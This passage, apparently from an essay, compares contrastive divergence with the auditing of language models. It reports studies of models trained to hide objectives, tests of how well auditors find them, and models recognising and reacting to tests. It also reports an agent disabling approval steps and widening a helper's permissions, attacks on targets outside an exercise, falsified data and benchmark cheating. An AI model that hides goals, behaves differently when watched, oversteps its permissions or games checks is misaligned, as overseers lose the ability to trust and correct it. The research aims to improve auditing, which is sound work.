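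An auditor can settle the question about the doors by building a maze with blue doors. Thinking to test colour is harder, because training data leave countless such questions open. Behaviour alone may also not be enough to support a claim about mesa-objectives, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, and two networks with different internals can behave alike in every test.

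### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had been trained to hide. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a language model 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to conceal these beliefs.

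Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, which was to exploit the supposed preferences (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *AuditBench* also describes a game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools was given the challenge from the Marks study and also uncovered the hidden objective.

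*Diff Mining* found traces of the same objective in the model's probabilities. The method looks for the tokens whose scores fine-tuning has changed most on ordinary text. It found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false beliefs. On Spanish text it found colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish. The density here provides evidence about the objective that the model would not state unprompted in conversation. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs, and an auditor without it would still have to work out why "chocolate" mattered.

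Internal features can also help confirm a suspicion. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including promotion of an invented dessert brand. It found internal features whose strongest examples named the objective. Suppressing those features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of responses to none, and the matched controls never showed it. This is good causal evidence, but the investigators found the features by comparing prompts that triggered the behaviour with prompts that did not, so they already knew what triggered it.

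Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

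| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools sampled from the model in ways that ordinary users never do. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it produced messages from fictional users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator found the behaviour this way in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Sampling from a model the way users do may therefore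 be a poor way to test a claim about what training put into it.

Extra information sometimes hurt the investigation. The honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. *Audit tools of the trade*, a paper from October 2026, adds that an automated auditor's results can change with the context it is given.

Success also depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour was trained into the model. Averaged over the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group, trained on documents, to 22.2% for the hardest, trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that even these models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arise during normal training,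 because narrow fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace.

These rates determine how much reassurance a clean result can give. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model hides one of these behaviours, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch the behaviour 22.2% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44%. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models, and at that rate finding nothing would lower the probability to 12%.

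## Where does the comparison with contrastive divergence break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly where it relies on an exact target. The target of contrastive divergence (CD) is the maximum-likelihood density, so the direction and size of its bias can be calculated, but instructions such as "be helpful" or "be honest" define no such density. Language models also differ from Markov chains in what extra computation does, how training ends, where their inputs come from and whether they can detect a test. Each difference rules out an inference that an auditor might want to draw from CD.

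### A target without a formula

In the two-unit machine, an auditor could report the gap between the maximum-likelihood and CD-1 models as a difference in probability, a difference in weight or a KL divergence. These measures give different numbers, but all three are zero exactly when the two densities are the same.

Honesty has no such measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a language model released that September, includes two honesty tests. One counts misleading statements in the model's final report on a coding task, such as a claim to have run a check it never ran. The other gives the model a question that requires a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the model fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed 4 times as often as Astra on the first test and 10 times as often on the second.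 Neither ratio is the true difference in honesty, and a model could score perfectly on both tests and still mislead people about something else.

An auditor therefore cannot measure how far a model is from being honest, whereas Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton could measure the CD bias and found that it was usually below 5% of the model's error. The auditor can still compare two models, or two ways of running one model, on the same test. Developers can also choose an exact target, such as the density that a reward defines, and measure a model's distance from it, but that distance doesn't show whether the reward captures honesty.

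### More reasoning does not converge to anything

An extra MCMC step never takes the distribution of the samples further from the nominal density. An auditor who suspects that a sampler stopped too early can run it for longer, and its samples will eventually follow the density that the parameters define.

Language models use extra computation differently. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort the model puts into it. For a question q and an effort setting e,

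p(answer given q and e) = sum over all reasoning texts r of p(r given q and e) × p(answer given q, e and r)

Ordinary token-by-token sampling draws exactly from the distribution that each effort setting defines. Low and high effort define different distributions, and neither is more truly the model's distribution than the other, so a low-effort answer is not a rough approximation to a high-effort one.

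Apollo Research, a safety lab, measured one such difference in GPT-6 Astra, using six simulated environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Longer reasoning has more room for such remarks, so the rise need not mean that the model became more suspicious. If the remarks came at a constant rate per word, about a third more text would explain the rise. In either case, the result gives no reason to expect the percentage to settle at a final value with even more effort.

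So an auditor cannot find a language model's "true" behaviour by extending its reasoning. Power sampling is an exception among methods for language models, because its Markov chain has an explicit limiting distribution and more proposals bring the chain closer to it. The need to test each effort setting that users can choose does carry over from CD.

### Training that ends before a fixed point

If CD training reaches a fixed point, where the average update is zero, repeating the training protocol is certain to reproduce the matched moments. Developers of large language models usually stop training when they have used the planned computation or when test results look good, so they cannot assume they have reached a fixed point.

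Even a fixed point would guarantee less than it does in CD. Suppose a language model has an adjustable offset for each token, which it adds to that token's score before converting the scores to probabilities. In maximum-likelihood training, the derivative of the average log-probability with respect to this offset is

(frequency of the token in the training text) − (average probability the model gives it after real text)

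At a fixed point, a token's frequency in the training data equals the average probability the model gives it. But that average uses real text as the context, whereas a model in use continues its own text. Its contexts may differ from the real ones, so the token may appear more or less often than in the training data. The CD condition, by contrast, is about the sampler's own outputs.

After this first stage, developers train the model further with other objectives. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers also publish the intermediate stages. Another language model read the responses to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and looked for signs that Olmo thought it was being tested. The percentages of responses with at least a weak sign were:

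| Training stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After training on example answers | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning version | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Because the stages have different objectives, the sequence has no single fixed point, and an auditor cannot assume that a result for one version holds for the next. This matters because outside testers often work before release, as Apollo did with a near-final version of Astra. The auditor can still measure the released model directly, and would need to do so even with a CD-style guarantee, since matched moments leave most of a distribution unchecked.

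### Inputs that depend on earlier actions

A short-run sampler starts every run with noise from the same distribution, so an auditor can repeat the procedure exactly. But an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, affects its own later inputs. If it deletes a file or gives itself new permissions, every later step starts from a different situation.

OpenAI's simulation of Astra's use inside the company shows why this is hard to reproduce. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had Astra produce only the final turn, while a language model imitated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 cases (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

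Astra could take several actions within its turn, but a mix of other models had produced the earlier turns. The test therefore measures how Astra behaves in situations those models created, which may differ from the ones it would create. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each turn of widening its own permissions. It does harm only after widening them, in 10% of the turns that follow. If the earlier turns come from models that never widen their permissions, a test of single turns will find no harm. But about 9% of 100-turn sessions that the agent runs from the start will include harm.

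Widened permissions are plausible. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to look after some code. Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off the approval step for each action. A one-turn test can catch that decision but not what the helper does over the following week.

Using the same settings is therefore not enough to reproduce an agent's behaviour in deployment. A sampling protocol still applies, but for an agent it must include the environment and session length. The UK AI Security Institute came closer to such a protocol by testing Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where other language models responded to all its actions. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

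Such a test is only as good as its simulator. In OpenAI's simulation, a judge that saw the real and simulated versions of a task side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulation was good but still distinguishable, and the model under test may also notice the difference.

### A system that can recognise a test

A language model may respond differently to an auditor than to a user, whereas Gibbs sampling of a two-unit machine gives both the same distribution of results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

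GPT-6 Astra already recognised them often. Apollo's figure was 41.1% at extra-high effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's more realistic simulation of coding work, the figure was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, although other models had written them.

These figures cover only what a model writes in its reasoning. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the underlying ability by asking 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests (413) or real use (333). For each model, they chose up to five yes-or-no questions that worked best. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of three companies did best within its family.

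Some of this ability may have little to do with tests. In a separate comparison, models of every family tended to rate real conversations as more natural when a Claude model wrote the replies. The identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues also prompted the models to consider the question, so their results do not show how often a model would consider it unprompted or act on the answer.

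A model's internal activity can also differ between tests and ordinary use when its responses show no sign of this. Heidari and colleagues looked for a direction in the internal activity of six open models that separated the two kinds of prompt. At the best layer of each model, the direction ranked a random pair of prompts correctly more than 70% of the time, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness. The direction barely predicted which responses would contain such a sign, and for four of the six models it did no better than a random direction. An auditor who discards every run whose output mentions a test may therefore keep many in which the model's internal activity still distinguishes the test from ordinary use.

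Recognition matters to an audit only if it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line at the start of a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was quick work on a single environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative. It also tested how the models react when told about the test, which is easier for them than recognising it themselves.

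Other researchers have intervened directly on models' awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker reports that removing reasoning about being tested from a model's chain of thought increased covert behaviour. These interventions are better evidence of causation than a correlation, but they could also disturb a model in ways unrelated to testing.

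A moderate ability to recognise tests is enough to make an audit misleading. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which is within the range of accuracy Li and colleagues found. Suppose also that it misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of the others. It will then misbehave in 2% of tests and 8% of real conversations. Testing more conversations would make the estimate of 2% more precise without bringing it closer to 8%.

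The UK institute's cybersecurity test could also overstate the danger, if Astra attacked outside targets only because it had correctly identified them as fake. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model's judgment that its targets are fake is not very reassuring.

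In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model run with its deployed settings will behave as it does in deployment, as a Markov chain would. But a model can react to a test only through some difference in its input, so it would have nothing to recognise if test inputs followed exactly the same distribution as real ones. Auditors can try to bring the two distributions closer. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios for Petri, its automated auditor, and added a classifier to make the auditor's messages more realistic. Across ten models, both changes lowered the rate at which models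 showed awareness of the test.

### Is the lesson just distribution shift?

A defender of the comparison can accept all five differences, because the argument relies only on the claim that evidence gathered under one protocol does not automatically carry over to another. CD proves this even in a very favourable case, where the model has a single weight, the sampler has no faults and every probability is known. An auditor of a much more complicated system therefore cannot assume that evidence will carry over.

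Measurements on language models support the same claim. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy telling them when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while Astra's rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% to 4.5%). Nobody could have predicted from the results without the policy which rates would change.

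The best objection is that this is ordinary distribution shift, in which a system tested under one set of conditions may behave differently under another. Auditors knew about that without CD. For judging whether an instruction changes how often an agent spends money without permission, OpenAI's experiment is better evidence than any calculation on a two-unit machine. On this view, CD adds something only if it supports a prediction that a general warning about changed conditions does not.

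When the target is explicit, the theory provides more than a general warning about changing the sampler. For the Gaussian model trained with short runs, it gives the exact variance of the outputs at any other running time, and therefore the direction and size of the change. It also shows that a more accurate sampler can produce worse outputs, which a general warning would not lead anyone to expect.

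The comparison with CD is most clearly useful for restricted Boltzmann machines and neural energy models trained with short chains. It also applies to reinforcement learning with mismatched sampling and training programs, because the training program's probabilities define the correct update and the sampling error gets into the parameters. Guided diffusion and power sampling also have explicit targets, so the gap between target and output is well defined, but it arises after training and therefore has a different cause from the gap in CD.

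The objection holds for claims about an assistant's honesty, an agent's conduct over long sessions, or a model's behaviour when its input suggests that nobody is watching. For these claims, CD is only an illustration, and the case for caution has to rest on experiments with those systems.

Some claims about a language model are about an exact distribution, such as the claim that a provider is serving the published weights. Others, such as the claim that the model is honest, are not.
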